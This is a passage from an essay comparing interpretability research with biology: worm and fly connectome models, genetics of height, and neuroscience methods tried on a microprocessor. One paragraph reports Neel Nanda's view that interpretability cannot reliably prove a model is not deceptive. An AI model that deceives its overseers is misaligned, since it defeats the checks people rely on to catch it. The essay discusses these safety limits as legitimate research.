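He also compares interpretability researchers to early anatomists, who described what they found in dissections before anyone had organising principles. The comparison explains why a young field might have many descriptions and little theory. It doesn't show that theory will follow, because a field that never develops a theory would look the same at this stage.

The historical argument also depends on a large research effort. Gurnee and colleagues believe that people can fully interpret neural networks and even reverse engineer them, but only with an effort comparable to the one that went into biology, which would take far more than a few hundred researchers.

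### Useful knowledge and safety-grade knowledge

The successes that Gurnee and colleagues cite are successes in controlling biological systems, and biologists achieved them with partial knowledge, as the makers of Gleevec did. Boyden and Kording complain that companies developing drugs for brain diseases still depend on long clinical trials, and that most candidate drugs fail. A clinical trial is like testing an AI model by watching what it does. Companies can't skip trials, because knowing a drug's mechanism doesn't tell them everything the drug will do.

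Relying on interpretability for safety often requires knowing that a network contains no dangerous behaviour, including behaviour it hasn't shown yet. Biologists rarely have that kind of knowledge about an organism. The history of biology is therefore good evidence that interpretability will become useful, but it gives little support to the full reverse engineering that Gurnee and colleagues expect.

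Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the appendix, has since lowered his expectations. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) writes that he used to see interpretability as a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, perhaps the only one, but no longer does. Researchers may find evidence that a model is deceptive, but proving that it isn't is far harder, since they could have missed the deception. He suggests a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe as a rough idea of high reliability. He doesn't think tests of a model's outputs can reach this level either, so he would use them alongside interpretability, in the hope that the two fail in different cases.

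In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained why his team at Google DeepMind had moved away from complete reverse engineering, towards work that it can check on today's models. He still compares the field to biology. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that it sometimes feels like an attempt to invent "the biology of neural networks", and he wants people to learn from it whether a model's behaviour should worry them.

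Nanda's pessimism about reliability applies to research by humans. He says he can't reason well about what would happen if thousands of capable AI systems took over the work and, for example, inspected every feature of a model in detail.

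## Why the worm's wiring diagram did not predict its behaviour

The worm's connectome may have explained little because it left out important facts, or because even a complete description would not have been enough. For decades biologists couldn't tell which, because nobody had measured how neurons across the worm's head affect one another. Such measurements now show that the wiring diagram lacked a good deal of important information.

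### What the wiring diagram could do

The connectome's best result was the touch circuit. *The neural circuit for touch sensitivity in Caenorhabditis elegans* (Chalfie, Sulston and colleagues, 1985) describes a circuit of six touch receptors, five pairs of interneurons (neurons that link other neurons) and 69 motor neurons. The researchers tested it by using a laser to kill the cells that would have developed into particular neurons.

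This kind of test can miss neurons that belong to a circuit, because an animal can sometimes compensate for a neuron killed early in development by reorganising the others (Rabinowitch and Schafer, 2008). But the worms in the touch experiments did lose their responses, so this objection does little to weaken the evidence for the touch circuit.

Researchers had not run such tests on most of the head. *Studies on the Development and Organisation of the Nervous System*, an early analysis of the worm's anatomy, notes that nobody had recorded from the neurons of the nerve ring, the dense bundle of nerve fibres in the head. Apart from the touch circuit, its suggestions about function were based almost entirely on anatomy.

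A biologist who could see the connections of the simplified car unit described earlier, but not its weights or threshold, couldn't tell that it detects cars. With a window weight of −1 and a threshold of 0, for example, a unit with the same wiring would respond to bicycles but not cars.

### Stimulating one neuron at a time

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, directly measured how activating one neuron affects the others, rather than inferring it from the wiring. They engineered worms in which a flash of light activates a neuron and active neurons glow more brightly. Coloured markers let them identify each cell. They held each worm still under a microscope, stimulated one neuron every 30 seconds for up to 40 minutes, and recorded how the others responded.

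Across 113 worms, Randi and colleagues measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head. They classed a pair as functionally connected if the second neuron responded to stimulation of the first consistently enough to stand out from its ordinary fluctuations. Only 1,310 pairs, or 6 per cent, met this standard. The other 94 per cent cannot all be counted as unconnected, because there was a separate test for being unconnected and many pairs passed neither test.

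A functional connection can also run through other neurons. The shortest wired route between two functionally connected neurons averaged 2.1 steps. Pairs with a direct synapse were more likely to be functionally connected than pairs further apart, but a large fraction of the directly wired pairs met the test for having no functional connection.

Synapse counts describe only direct connections, so Randi and colleagues needed a model to predict neurons' responses from the whole wiring diagram. They simulated the network with connection strengths based on synapse counts, signs (excitatory or inhibitory) estimated from gene expression, and common assumptions about timing. Then they stimulated each simulated neuron and compared the predicted changes in voltage with the measured changes in brightness, using a single scaling factor to convert one into the other.

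Pairs with a large predicted response did tend to have a larger measured response. Even so, the overall agreement was poor, with an R² below zero. R² compares a model's errors with those of someone who predicts the average every time:

R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from always predicting the average)

R² is 1 for a perfect model, 0 for a model that does no better than predicting the average every time, and negative for a model that does worse. Suppose three pairs of neurons have measured responses of 2, 3 and 4, and a model predicts 0, 0 and 4. Its squared errors total 4 + 9 + 0 = 13, while predicting the average, 3, each time gives 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. R² is then 1 − 13/2 = −5.5, even though the model correctly identified the strongest response. The worm model similarly predicted almost no response for some pairs that responded strongly.

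Wrong signs and strengths for the connections could have caused this failure. Many neurons send both excitatory and inhibitory signals to the same partner. The neuron AFD, for example, has the machinery to inhibit the neuron AIY with the transmitter glutamate, but it excites AIY with a neuropeptide, a small protein-like signalling molecule. Biologists who estimate the sign from the glutamate would wrongly label the connection inhibitory.

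Randi and colleagues therefore used a computer to find the connection strengths and signs that best fitted their measurements, without adding any connection missing from the wiring diagram. Agreement improved but stayed poor, even though they had fitted the strengths to the same data they used to test the model. Unless the model's other simplifications are to blame, no set of strengths for the known synapses would have been enough.

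### Signals outside the wiring

Neurons also communicate through extrasynaptic signalling, in which they release molecules that diffuse through the surrounding fluid to other cells without crossing a synapse. Electron micrographs don't show which cells respond to these molecules. To find out how much this signalling matters, Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment with 18 worms that had a mutation in the gene *unc-31*. These worms can't properly release the packets that carry neuropeptides and some other transmitters, although their ordinary synapses still work.

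The mutants, with part of their signalling disabled, had a smaller proportion of functional connections than normal worms. Their responses matched the anatomical predictions better than those of normal worms did, but agreement was still poor.

The neuron RID affects other neurons in ways the wiring diagram misses. It has few outgoing synapses, all of them weak, and the model predicted that three types of neuron, URX, ADL and AWB, would not respond to it. All three responded strongly in normal worms, but weakly or not at all in the mutants. The shortest wired routes from RID to these cells depend on single synaptic contacts that appear in only one of four mapped worms. However, all three types have receptors for peptides that RID releases.

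Randi and colleagues then searched for other pairs with a functional connection in normal worms and none in the mutants. They found 53, which they regard as a minimum because the search would miss any pair that also communicates through synapses. These signals arrived about as quickly as the rest, and the neuropeptides carrying them did much the same job as an ordinary transmitter. Biologists had mostly thought of neuropeptides as slow influences that make a neuron more or less excitable.

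Randi and colleagues also tried to predict which neurons are active together when nobody stimulates the worm. Synapse counts predicted this poorly, the full anatomical model did somewhat better, and the measured responses did best. Some of that success came from driving the simulation with whichever six neurons gave the best fit.

The worm's connectome lacked the signs and strengths of its connections, as well as whole channels of communication. Neither is missing for a neural network, because its owner has every weight and one unit can affect another only through the operations written in the program.

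This supports the optimists, but it doesn't explain the whole failure. Agreement stayed poor after Randi and colleagues fitted the strengths, and also in the mutants. The mutation blocks only one form of extrasynaptic signalling, and the model may have been wrong about timing or about how neurons combine their inputs. Responses also varied between trials and between animals in size, timing and even sign, presumably because of each worm's state and history. The worms weren't entirely normal either. After the drug treatment used in the experiment, freely moving worms of the engineered strain crawled at 0.02 millimetres per second, compared with 0.15 for ordinary worms.

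### Predicting the fly's neurons from wiring and a task

Results from the fruit fly are more encouraging. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp et al., 2024) models the part of the fly's brain that detects visual motion, using the connectome and a guess at what the circuit is for, but no recordings of its activity.

Their model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types, with about 1.5 million connections. The fly's visual system repeats nearly the same small circuit across its field of view, so they assumed that all neurons of one type behave alike. They also assumed that, for any given pair of types, the strength of a connection is proportional to its number of synapses, and they used data on transmitters and receptors to determine whether each connection excites or inhibits. This left 734 unknown numbers, such as the strength of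 a single synapse between each pair of types. Without the connectome there would have been well over a million.

Lappalainen and colleagues set these numbers by training the model to estimate motion in video clips, with the same methods that engineers use on ordinary neural networks. A second, smaller network turned the activity of the simulated neurons into an estimate of motion. It received the activity from only one instant at a time, so the fly model had to detect the motion.

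They trained 50 versions and compared the ten best with the results of 26 earlier studies. Biologists had established whether each of 32 cell types responds more strongly to light getting brighter or darker. The typical prediction of the ten models was correct for all 32, and the single best model was correct for 30. The models also correctly predicted that T4 neurons detect moving bright edges and T5 neurons detect moving dark ones.

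Neither the wiring diagram nor training on the task was enough alone. With the full wiring diagram but the unknown numbers set at random, the model still predicted well whether neurons prefer brighter or darker light, but it predicted poorly which neurons respond to the direction of motion. When the model was trained but its wiring diagram showed only which cell types connect, not which individual cells, it predicted activity poorly.

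The detail the model needed depended on what it was predicting. It needed the signs of the connections to predict a neuron's preference for brighter or darker light. Knowing which individual cells connect was enough to predict whether a neuron is sensitive to direction, but not which direction it prefers. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) reports a similar division in a model of the fly larva, where the number and weight of connections determine the gross response and the exact wiring determines where inputs go.

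The fly and worm results are compatible because the fly modellers had an easier job. They knew roughly what their circuit computes, and its repeated structure left them with few unknowns. They also had to predict mainly which stimuli each type of neuron responds to most strongly, whereas Randi and colleagues tried to predict the size of the response in every pair of neurons. The fly model leaves out electrical synapses and the chemical signals that change how neurons behave. Its success suggests that these matter less for detecting motion than extrasynaptic signals do in the worm's head, but it is not evidence about their role in the fly's other behaviour.

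In a test more directly relevant to interpretability, Lappalainen and colleagues built artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits, then tried to reconstruct the activity of individual neurons from the wiring and the task, without the connection strengths. When 10 per cent of the possible connections existed, the median correlation between reconstructed and true activity was 0.85. When 80 per cent existed, it fell to 0.38. Adding rough estimates of the strengths raised the correlation above 0.9 at every density. Wiring alone is therefore a poor guide to neuron activity in a densely connected network, but the owner of an artificial network also has the exact strengths and doesn't have to rely on wiring alone.

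The worm's wiring was a poor guide to its behaviour, even though the worm should be an easy case by this measure. Sar, Patton and colleagues (2026), in *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*, count 2,194 one-way chemical connections among 279 neurons, about 3 per cent of the possible number. Prediction probably failed because biologists had no single task they could use to determine the unknown numbers, and because some of the signals don't pass through the wiring.

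### From a complete model to an explanation

Lappalainen and colleagues could also examine their working model to see how T4 detects direction. The neuron receives fast excitation from one place in the visual field and delayed inhibition from a place to one side. When an edge moves in the preferred direction, the excitation arrives before the inhibition can cancel it, but when the edge moves the other way, the two coincide and the neuron does not respond.

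This explanation fits into a few sentences and came from a model in which every connection strength was available, which supports the optimists. However, earlier experiments on real flies had already found the mechanism, so Lappalainen and colleagues knew what a correct answer should look like. A harder test will be whether the model's new predictions are correct. For instance, in the model, connections between T4 neurons play an important role in strengthening their response, and the results suggest that another type of neuron, TmY3, may belong to a separate pathway for detecting motion.

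The 50 versions also differed in the motion that one subtype of T4 neuron preferred. In some versions it preferred upward motion, as it does in the fly, in others it preferred downward motion, and in the rest it had no preference. All had the same wiring, and the three groups had similar average errors on the task, at 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively. The upward and downward versions used different mechanisms, with the preferences for brighter and darker light swapped between Mi4 and Mi9, two of the cell types that feed T4. A researcher with only one trained model could have explained that model correctly and still been wrong about the fly.

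Researchers who study a neural network directly can't make that particular mistake, because they are examining the network itself rather than a reconstruction of it. But researchers can make it if they train a second network to imitate the first and then explain the imitation.

### How much recording it takes to fill the gaps

A single measurement is enough to resolve the T4 case. If a biologist records from the real T4 neuron, finds that it prefers upward motion and discards every version that disagrees, the remaining versions also have the right preferences for two other cell types, Mi4 and Mi9.

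Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, offer a general theory of such cases. Their theory starts from the fact that a wiring diagram leaves the physiological properties of individual neurons unknown. They simulated a "teacher" network to stand for the real nervous system, then trained a "student" network to reproduce the teacher's activity. The student had the same wiring but different properties in its neurons and synapses. They found that the shared wiring was often not enough to make the two networks behave alike, even when the task was fixed.

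According to the abstract of a 2024 talk on the theory, listed on the seminar site World Wide, recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons can remove the ambiguity. The student then matches the teacher even in the unrecorded neurons. Experimenters can also use the theory to choose which neurons to record first.

If this holds in animals, biologists may not need to measure everything before they can simulate a brain. But the student network has complete and correct wiring, whereas the worm's connectome omits peptide signals. Adjusting the properties of the known connections can't make up for a channel missing from the model. Randi and colleagues ran into this problem when they fitted the connection strengths and still got poor agreement.

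### Models of the worm since the atlas

More recent models of the worm combine the connectome with other data. In *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, Morrison and Young (2025) state that anatomy without physiology does not predict activity. They simulated 15 neurons that control whether the worm crawls forward or backward. They used the connectome to set which neurons could affect which, and recordings of the worm's brain to set the signs and strengths of the synapses.

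Their model switches between forward and backward states in an irregular pattern much like the real worm's. This is progress, but the model relies heavily on recordings of living worms, which supply the activity of the 112 other neurons that provide its input. Morrison and Young also left out two types of neuron strongly linked to movement, PVC and DVA, because the recordings didn't include them. The model shows that wiring and recordings together can reproduce one important behaviour of a small group of neurons.

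Nearly forty years after the wiring diagram appeared, even the signs of the connections are still partly guesswork. In *CeDNe*, Moza and Zhang (2025) built software that combines the worm's wiring, gene expression, neuropeptides and recorded activity. They assigned a transmitter to a connection if the sending neuron produces it and the receiving neuron has a receptor for it. This gave one candidate for about 83 per cent of 3,709 connections, two candidates for 2 per cent and none for the remaining 15 per cent. Knowing the transmitter would not always settle the sign either, as AFD and AIY show.

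Sar and colleagues simulated the worm's 279 body neurons from the connectome, using the common assumption that 26 of them are inhibitory and the rest excitatory. Their main findings held up when they instead used predictions of excitation and inhibition based on gene expression. In the simulation, electrical connections had the most influence on which neurons respond together. But these findings are about a model, and Sar and colleagues still describe the relation between the worm's structure, activity and behaviour as unresolved. They cite evidence that the same wiring supports different patterns of activity when the worm roams for food and when it stays in one place.

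### Which of these problems neural networks share

Researchers know the sign and strength of every connection in a neural network, and there are no hidden channels between its units, but changing state is more complicated. A language model's weights stay fixed while it answers a question, but the preceding text can change what it does with the next word, so researchers can't describe a unit's role from one context alone. Unlike worm biologists, they can at least record the entire state.

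Copies of a neural network are identical, but two networks trained separately can differ, just as two animals can, even if the networks do the same job equally well. An explanation of one may not hold for the other.

| Cause of failure | What happens in the worm | Do neural networks share it? | What would show how much it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown signs | AFD excites AIY although its glutamate machinery suggests inhibition | No, every weight has a sign | Measure the signs of direct connections and put them into the anatomical model |
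| Unknown strengths | Modellers use synapse counts as a stand-in | No for units; strengths between features take further work | Measure direct strengths in some worms and predict responses in others |
| Hidden channels | At least 53 pairs seem to communicate only outside synapses | No, the program contains every route | Add peptide signals to the model and see whether it fits normal worms |
| Changing state | The same pair responds differently from trial to trial | Partly; context changes the response, but researchers can record it | Repeat the atlas in worms that are moving freely, and compare states |
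| Differences between animals | Some contacts appear in only one of four mapped worms | Not between copies, but separately trained networks differ | Record a worm's activity and then map the same worm |

These experiments would show why the wiring diagram failed to predict the worm's activity. To learn whether missing information also explains why they understand so little of that activity, biologists would need a model with all five gaps filled, such as the digital twin that Haspel and colleagues want to build. The model would also have to predict the responses of worms whose data weren't used to make it. If biologists could then find short, correct explanations of how the worm chooses when to turn or where to look for food, missing information was the main obstacle, and interpretability researchers no longer face it. If biologists still couldn't explain these choices after years of trying,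 that would be strong evidence that complete information isn't enough.

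## Why the human genome did not explain most traits

The worm's wiring diagram left out signals that matter, but the human genome sequence is almost complete, so gaps can't be the main reason it explained so little. Geneticists have found several other reasons, and whether they apply to neural networks depends partly on what in a network corresponds to a genome.

### Thousands of variants with tiny effects

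People's genomes differ at millions of places. Geneticists call each difference a variant, and most of the common ones are a change of one letter. To find the variants that affect height, geneticists test each variant in a large group of people, checking whether those with one letter are taller on average than those with another. They run about a million tests, so they accept only very strong statistical evidence.

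Height is a good test case because it is strongly inherited and easy to measure. According to *Predicting Physical Appearance from DNA Data*, the first three of these studies covered more than 50,000 people and found 54 places in the genome linked to height, which explained only about 5 per cent of the variation. In *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height*, Yengo, Vedantam and colleagues (2022) used data from 5.4 million people and found 12,111 variants, in regions that cover about a fifth of the genome. These variants explain 40 per cent of the variation among people of European ancestry. That is nearly everything that common variants can explain in this group, so a bigger study of the same kind would add little.

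The share of variation explained is the same R² that Randi and colleagues used for the worm. If R² is 0.4, the typical prediction error is √(1 − 0.4), or about 0.77, times the error from guessing the average height for everyone. So even with a study this large, the predictions reduce the error by less than a quarter.

A list of 12,111 variants does not explain how a body grows, but the variants are densest near genes with a relevant biological role. Yengo and colleagues found that identifying the biological processes involved takes smaller studies than identifying the individual genes. Geneticists could therefore give a rough account of the processes well before they had a full list of the genes.

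The 12,111 variants explain only 10 to 20 per cent of the variation in height among people of other ancestries, although their effects seem to be similar. This is probably because many of them are markers, which don't affect height themselves but tend to be inherited with a nearby variant that does. How often the two are inherited together differs between populations. Neural network researchers can avoid this problem by changing a weight and observing the result, but they run into a version of it when they only look for correlations. Bolukbasi and colleagues, for example, found that the same neuron in BERT seemed to mean different things in different collections of text.

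### Whether a few genes do most of the work

Geneticists once expected far fewer variants to affect a trait than they do now. In 1999, a team studying autism concluded that at least 15 places in the genome must be involved, which seemed a strikingly high number, according to *An expanded view of complex traits* (Boyle, Li and Pritchard, 2017). That paper estimated that more than 100,000 variants have separate effects on height. The estimate counts weak signals as well as those that pass the strict statistical test. The median variant was associated with a height difference of 0.14 millimetres, about a tenth of the median for variants that pass the test.

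The signals also appeared in unexpected places. For schizophrenia, genes active mainly in the brain had the largest effect per variant, but genes active in many tissues contributed more in total because there are so many of them.

Boyle and colleagues proposed the omnigenic model to explain this. In this model, a modest number of core genes affect a trait directly. Genes regulate one another through such a dense network that nearly any gene active in the relevant cells slightly affects the core genes. These peripheral genes vastly outnumber the core genes, so together they account for most of the inherited variation in the trait.

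Liu, Li and Pritchard (2019) turned the idea into a formal model in *Trans Effects on Gene Expression Can Drive Omnigenic Inheritance*. In their model, a variant's many weak effects on core genes can add up to a large effect on a trait if shared regulation makes those genes respond in the same direction. Suppose a trait is the sum of the activity of 100 core genes, and a variant in a peripheral gene changes the activity of each by 0.01. The trait changes by 1 if all the changes go in the same direction, but they cancel out if half go up and half go down.

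Wray, Wijmenga and colleagues (2018), in *Common Disease Is More Complex Than Implied*, reject the assumption that only a few genes are core. Healthy people carry about 100 mutations that disable genes, which suggests that the body has many backup mechanisms. A common disease might have so many core genes that the distinction between core genes and the rest is meaningless. They also regard "omnigenic" as a new name for a century-old model in which every gene has a tiny effect. Many of the genes found so far may look irrelevant to a disease only because biologists don't yet know what those genes do.

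Later evidence supports parts of the model but does not settle the dispute. *GWAS of three molecular traits highlights core genes and pathways* reports that even the level of urate, a single chemical in the blood, can depend on a huge number of variants as well as on identifiable core genes. *Exploring the omnigenic architecture of selected complex traits* reports that peripheral genes have widespread effects on core genes, through networks that differ strongly between cell types.

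The dispute matters for interpretability because units in a neural network are connected at least as densely as genes. If networks resemble the omnigenic model, researchers could describe a small core circuit for a behaviour and treat the rest as many minor influences. There may be no small core if the account Wray and colleagues prefer fits networks better.

### How much heritability is still missing

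Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within a particular population, that is due to genetic differences:

h² = variation due to genetic differences / total variation

Geneticists can estimate a trait's heritability, the share of its variation that comes from genetic differences, by measuring how much more alike close relatives are than distant ones. For years these estimates were much higher than the share that known genetic variants explained, and the gap became known as missing heritability.

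*Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes* (Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed the whole genomes of 347,630 people in Britain, including rare variants that earlier studies had missed. It estimated the combined effect of 40 million variants without having to identify which ones were responsible. On average across 34 traits and diseases, the variants accounted for about 88 per cent of the heritability estimated from relatives. For height, the heritability estimated from the variants was 0.71, compared with 0.88 from relatives.

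So most of the missing heritability was in the genome. The exact percentage is less certain, partly because everyone in the study had European ancestry. The estimates from relatives may also be too high. The Infinitesimal's *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered* argues that relatives share environments as well as genes, and that these methods can't fully separate the effects of the two.

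Wainschtein and colleagues also found that the average heritability across the 34 traits was only 0.28, so someone who knew the effect of every variant and added them up would still fail to predict most of the variation in a typical trait. The specific variants they could identify explained 31 per cent of the heritability due to common variants and 11 per cent of that due to rare ones, which is only 7 or 8 per cent of all the variation in an average trait. Geneticists know that other variants in the sequence account for the rest of the heritability, but they don't know where those variants are.

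A trained network has no missing heritability in this sense, because its weights and input fully determine its output, apart from rounding errors and any deliberate randomness in choosing words. But researchers, like the geneticists, can know that a behaviour comes from the weights and still be unable to tell which ones.

### Essential genes with no known function

The number of human genes and variants can't fully explain the difficulty, because biologists have had similar trouble with a far simpler organism. In 2016 researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute built a bacterium with only 473 genes, after removing nearly every gene it could grow without. They didn't know what 149 of the remaining genes did, although the cell needed most of them to live or grow at a reasonable speed.

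By 2019 researchers had reduced the number of genes without a clear function to about 90, in a slightly larger version of the cell with 493 genes. Around 30 of the 90 were strictly essential. The share of genes without a clear function had fallen from nearly a third to less than a fifth in three years.

This problem does have a counterpart in neural networks. Removing a part can show that a system needs it, but not what the part does, as in Lazebnik's story about the radio. Network researchers are better placed than biologists to find out what the part does, since they can record all of its inputs and outputs.

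### Sequence models that predict without explaining

Some biologists now use neural networks to predict what a change in DNA will do. AlphaGenome, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, takes in up to a million letters of DNA and predicts, for example, how a variant will affect the activity of nearby genes. This is still a long way from predicting a person's height, but biologists could not make this kind of prediction just by having the genome sequence.

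Nobody can yet explain most of these predictions. In *Position*, Zhou, Huang and Li (2026) tested five popular methods for identifying which DNA letters a model relied on. They trained three DNA models to predict where five proteins attach to DNA, then compared the explanations with binding sites confirmed by experiment. The methods often disagreed, and the average rank correlation between any two was below 0.4. All five usually found roughly where CTCF, a protein with a long and distinctive binding site, attaches when they were applied to the best-studied model. They nearly always missed the binding sites of two other proteins, SP1 and TBP.

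The methods may have described the model correctly even where they missed the binding site. SP1 attaches to stretches rich in the letters G and C, so a model could predict its binding fairly well from the overall mix of letters without recognising the site. A correct explanation of such a model would also miss the site. But when Zhou and colleagues masked the letters that each method ranked highest, the predictions for SP1 and TBP barely changed. Either the methods had picked the wrong letters, or the models relied on so many letters that no short list could explain the prediction. All five methods trace a prediction to the input, so the results provide little evidence about methods that look for features inside the network.

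Results from those methods are mixed. *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) reports that sparse autoencoders found features for known binding sites and structural patterns in models of proteins. But in models trained on the gene activity of single cells, other researchers found circuits that reflected which genes are active together rather than which genes control which. In another experiment, networks learned to predict the orbits of planets accurately without learning Newton's laws.

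Posner and colleagues conclude that interpreting a model is different from interpreting the world. This is a serious problem for a biologist who hopes to learn about cells from a model, but less serious for someone who wants to know whether an AI system is safe, because they want to understand the model itself, including any shortcuts it has learned. Experience with sequence models does confirm that researchers can have good predictions long before they have an explanation, even with access to every weight.

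### What in a network corresponds to a genome

A genome and a network's weights are both long lists of values that nobody chose individually, but they produce behaviour in different ways. A genome affects a person's height through proteins, cells and some twenty years of growth, during which food and illness also matter. A program computes a network's output directly from the weights and the input, by multiplying and adding.

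In this respect the genome is more like the training recipe. Training is also a long process, and its result depends on outside material (the training data) and partly on chance. The same recipe can give different results, as it did with the 50 versions of the fly model.

Predicting height from DNA is therefore something like predicting a neural network's behaviour from its code and data before it is trained. Interpretability researchers don't need to solve that hard problem because they start with the trained network, which is more like an adult body in which biologists could measure and change everything.

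The studies of height are also unlike interpretability because they look for the causes of differences between people. A gene that is identical in everyone therefore contributes nothing to heritability, even if nobody could grow without it. The equivalent for networks would be to train thousands of them in slightly different ways and find which differences made some better at arithmetic. This could be useful, but it would not show how any of them adds two numbers.

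Comparing the genome to a training recipe also has limits. Cells use their genome throughout life, whereas a recipe has no role once training ends. Engineers wrote the recipe and know what each line does, but evolution produced the genome by trial and error, much as training produces weights. The genome is therefore more like a set of weights for someone who wants to know what a particular gene does.

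The genome's failure to predict traits is weak evidence against interpretability, because it mostly concerns predicting a network from the instructions for building it. Interpretability research is more like finding out what individual genes do, and the difficulty of doing that, as in the minimal cell, is a better reason for caution.

An experiment on small networks could test this division. Researchers could train several hundred networks with slightly different data and random starting weights, then have two teams try to predict how each behaves on unusual inputs. One team would see only the training recipes, and the other would analyse only the weights, without running the networks on those inputs. If the second team did much better, the failure to predict traits from DNA would be a poor guide to what people can learn from weights. If neither did well, the pessimists would have a stronger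 case.

### Small effects and changing contexts in networks

One difficulty that could still carry over from genomes to weights is that a behaviour may depend on a great many parts, each with a small effect. Lieberum and colleagues traced most of the direct effect on Chinchilla's multiple-choice answers to a few dozen components, which makes this behaviour look much more concentrated than height. But some of those components were whole layers of neurons, and each layer could contain thousands of small effects.

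To measure this, researchers could count how many features or neurons they need to reproduce 80, 90 and 99 per cent of a behaviour, and repeat this in larger models. If the last few per cent always took thousands more parts, networks would have the same long tail as height. The tail would matter most if it determined what the model does in rare but dangerous situations. A part with a small effect may also still be important. Wray and colleagues point out that many approved drugs act on genes whose common variants have only small effects on disease.

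The effect of a feature in a neural network may also depend on context, as the effect of a gene depends on the type of cell. Researchers can check by changing the same feature while the model writes code, answers a medical question and translates a poem. If the effects are similar, one description of the feature is enough. Otherwise, researchers need a separate description for each context, and they have to know in advance which contexts matter.

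## Whether analysis methods find the right answer when it is known

Researchers with perfect data can still fail if their methods are poor. The worm and the genome offer no good way to test methods, because nobody knows the right explanation to compare the results with. Researchers can instead test their methods on a system that people already understand. Lazebnik imagined doing this with a radio, and Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording did it with a computer chip.

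### Neuroscience methods on a computer chip

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. An earlier team had photographed the chip through a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors, which act as switches, are connected. A simulator built from this wiring diagram runs real games and gives the state of every transistor at every moment. Jonas and Kording treated three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as if they were three behaviours of an animal.

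For a processor, the right answer is the account of how it works that computer science students learn. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then changes the contents of small stores called registers, often using a unit that does arithmetic. That unit contains adders, which are built from logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors.

Jonas and Kording first disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 each stopped two games, 186 stopped only one, and 1,565 made no difference. No transistor is specialised for a game, although a neuroscientist might conclude from these results that the chip has Donkey Kong transistors. Each transistor does a small part of some general job, such as adding two numbers, and we can learn little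 about that job from the transistor's effect on one game.

The other analyses also found real patterns, but none of them showed how the chip computes.

| Analysis | What it returned | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Several apparent types, such as transistors that hold a stored value | The chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups don't show how it computes |
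| Relating each transistor's activity to the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors with strong preferences | The examples they examined have no direct role in setting the brightness |
| Correlating transistors with one another | Weak correlations between pairs and strong ones across the chip, as in brains | What any of the transistors do |
| Averaging activity over regions | Rhythms that differ between regions, much like brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
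| Testing whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's | Some true influences, such as that of the registers on the accumulator, which holds results | In Pitfall, the accumulator's influence on the registers |
| Reducing all activity to six patterns | Patterns that follow the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory | How the chip processes an instruction |

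This case is clearer than the worm's. The information was complete, and a short explanation certainly exists because engineers designed the chip from one. So the fault must lie in the methods or in how Jonas and Kording used them.

They concede much of the second point. They recorded only the first seconds of three games, which used a narrow range of the chip's functions. Disabling transistors would have been more informative if they had made the chip repeat a single arithmetic operation, and they could have looked for adders if they had started from the hypothesis that it contains them. They left out such experiments because biologists can rarely make an animal perform one computation at a time.

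The history of the wiring diagram shows how much a good theory helps. The team that photographed the chip could not see one of its layers, but inferred 1,018 more transistors from the layout of the rest. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* had already made a similar point with a thought experiment, in which a neuropsychologist gathers a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows and discovers that a working display requires the video card. The moral was that neuroscientists keep discovering effects but have no standard theory from which to derive them.

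The study is therefore strong evidence that complete data and routine analysis are not enough, but weaker evidence about researchers who can choose their inputs and test hypotheses. People who study neural networks can do both. However, they rarely know in advance what to look for, whereas an engineer knows to look for an adder.

### A worm's nervous system in a fly's body

Methods can also fail in the opposite way, by producing a convincing but false model. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton and colleagues (2026) built one on purpose. They connected a simulation of the worm's 302 neurons to a simulated fruit fly, wiring the fly's sensors to the worm's sensory neurons at random. A separate network, the decoder, turned the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's six legs. They trained only the decoder, rewarding it for imitating the recorded steps of real flies.

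The simulated fly walked realistically and coordinated its legs properly, even though its network came from a worm, which has no legs. Brunton and colleagues call the model biologically meaningless. They think a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's network, because all the learning took place in the decoder.

The journal eLife published the preprint with comments from three reviewers, who liked the warning but found gaps in the argument. One pointed out that Brunton and colleagues had not tried a random network or a shuffled connectome. The other two suspected that the worm's wiring might contribute something. Worms crawl by bending rhythmically, and flies probably also walk using rhythm-generating circuits, so the decoder may have been using a real rhythm from the worm. In that case, the method might not work for behaviour such as navigating by sight. A short stretch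 of walking may also be easy to imitate.

One reviewer asked how Brunton and colleagues could have discovered that their model was useless if they hadn't known from the start. Interpretability researchers usually don't know the right answer beforehand. The missing experiment, testing whether a random network controls the legs just as well, would partly answer the reviewer's question. If it did, the good walking would be no evidence for the worm's wiring, and a researcher could learn this without knowing that the model was absurd.

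### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

Interpretability researchers have run this kind of control on their own methods. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested sparse autoencoders on transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and replaced the weights with random numbers, which left no learned computation for the autoencoders to find.

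They scored the features with a common automatic test. One language model describes a feature from passages in which it is active. A language model then uses the description to predict where the feature is active in other passages. In many settings, the features of random models scored about as well as those of trained ones, especially in larger models.

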